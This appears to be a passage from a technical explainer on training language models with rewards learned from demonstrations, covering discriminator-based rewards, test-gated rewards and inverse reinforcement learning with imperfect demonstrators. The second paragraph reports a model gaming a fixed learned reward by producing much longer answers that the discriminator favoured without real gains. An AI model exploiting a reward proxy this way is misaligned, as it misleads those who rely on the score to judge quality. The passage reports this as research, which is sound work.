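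PARED trains a model toward the demonstrators' typical feature values, not the best possible ones. Wiliński and colleagues show that the discriminator has nothing left to reward once the model's averages for the features, their squares and their products match the demonstrators'. If demonstrators averaged 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and the model averaged 8, the discriminator could reward less helpful answers. This problem is unlikely to arise when GPT-5.1 provides the demonstrations for a model with 3 billion parameters.

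The reward also needs regular updates. When the discriminator was kept fixed after its first fit, the SFT-trained Qwen model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator had learned to favour length, and it eventually scored the model's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the discriminator on recent answers kept the average near 648 tokens.

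### Why a discriminator inherits the demonstrators' flaws

A discriminator learns who wrote an answer, not whether it is good. If demonstrators and the model supply equal numbers of examples, an ideal discriminator gives answer $y$ the score

$$D(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}$$

where $p$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $\pi$ the model's. Suppose demonstrators give the sea-level time 60% of the time and the correct time 40%, while the model does the reverse. The wrong answer scores 0.6 and the right one 0.4, so training moves the model towards the mistake. With no penalty and an unrestricted discriminator, it settles when both scores are 0.5, which is when the model makes the mistake as often as the demonstrators do.

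A reward learned from demonstrations may not teach a model correctness, even when the demonstrations are correct. The best evidence from human-written demonstrations comes from *Right in the Right Way*, in which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 bugs with fixes written by people. With only a discriminator as the reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. Unlike the size of an edit, which is visible in the text, correctness depends on what the program does.

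The VARL method multiplies the discriminator's score by 1 if the program passes its tests and by 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as the ones people make. The tests, rather than the discriminator, keep the model from being rewarded for copying the demonstrators' mistakes, because a fix that fails them gets no reward even if it looks exactly like a person's.

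### What does loosen the tie

A reward based on restricted features can't copy a flaw that those features don't capture. PARED gives the same reward to two sets of cooking instructions with the same topic, length and quality scores, even if only one has the right cooking time. But the reward can't teach the right time either, and if SFT came first, the model may already have learned the wrong one. Damani and colleagues restrict the features because a discriminator given raw text can rely on wording or formatting.

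Samples from the model itself reveal mistakes that the model makes and the demonstrators don't, which training can then discourage. But they contain no independent information about what the demonstrators got wrong. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the general point that a reward model can only lose information from the data and that sampling can't create any.

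"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" attributes the success of reinforcement learning mainly to simple rewards. When checking an answer is easier than writing one, a simple reward is easy to learn, and training then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The paper's evidence comes from preference data, but the theory of learning from correct demonstrations suggests the same explanation. If forty people write demonstrations, a simple reward can't fit all their unrelated mistakes, but it can easily fit a mistake they share, such as using the sea-level cooking time at every altitude.

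A method can also allow for demonstrator error explicitly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the developer set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible reward. From the reward functions consistent with all these limits, they choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. A limit that is too low would rule out the true reward function. For example, if demonstrators are right 40% of the time, their true shortfall is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 would be too low.

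One test used five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five arithmetic tools and made wrong calls for the other four. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to score answers from this data and ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for a maximum-entropy method. Giving every answer the same score would have achieved 50%. The maximum-entropy method had learned to reward the most frequent calls, and most of those were wrong. The test did not train a model to maximise the learned scores, and each demonstrator was an expert with a tool that the others misused.

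Higher win rates over SFT can't show that a method corrects demonstrators' errors, because the gains may come from better imitation, longer answers or a style the judge likes. A better test would plant known errors in human-written demonstrations, some scattered and some shared by most writers, and count how many the trained model repeats. The baseline should include an SFT model sampled at a low temperature, which already removes many scattered errors with almost no extra effort. To show that it corrects demonstrators, reward learning would also have to remove shared errors without seeing the correct answers.
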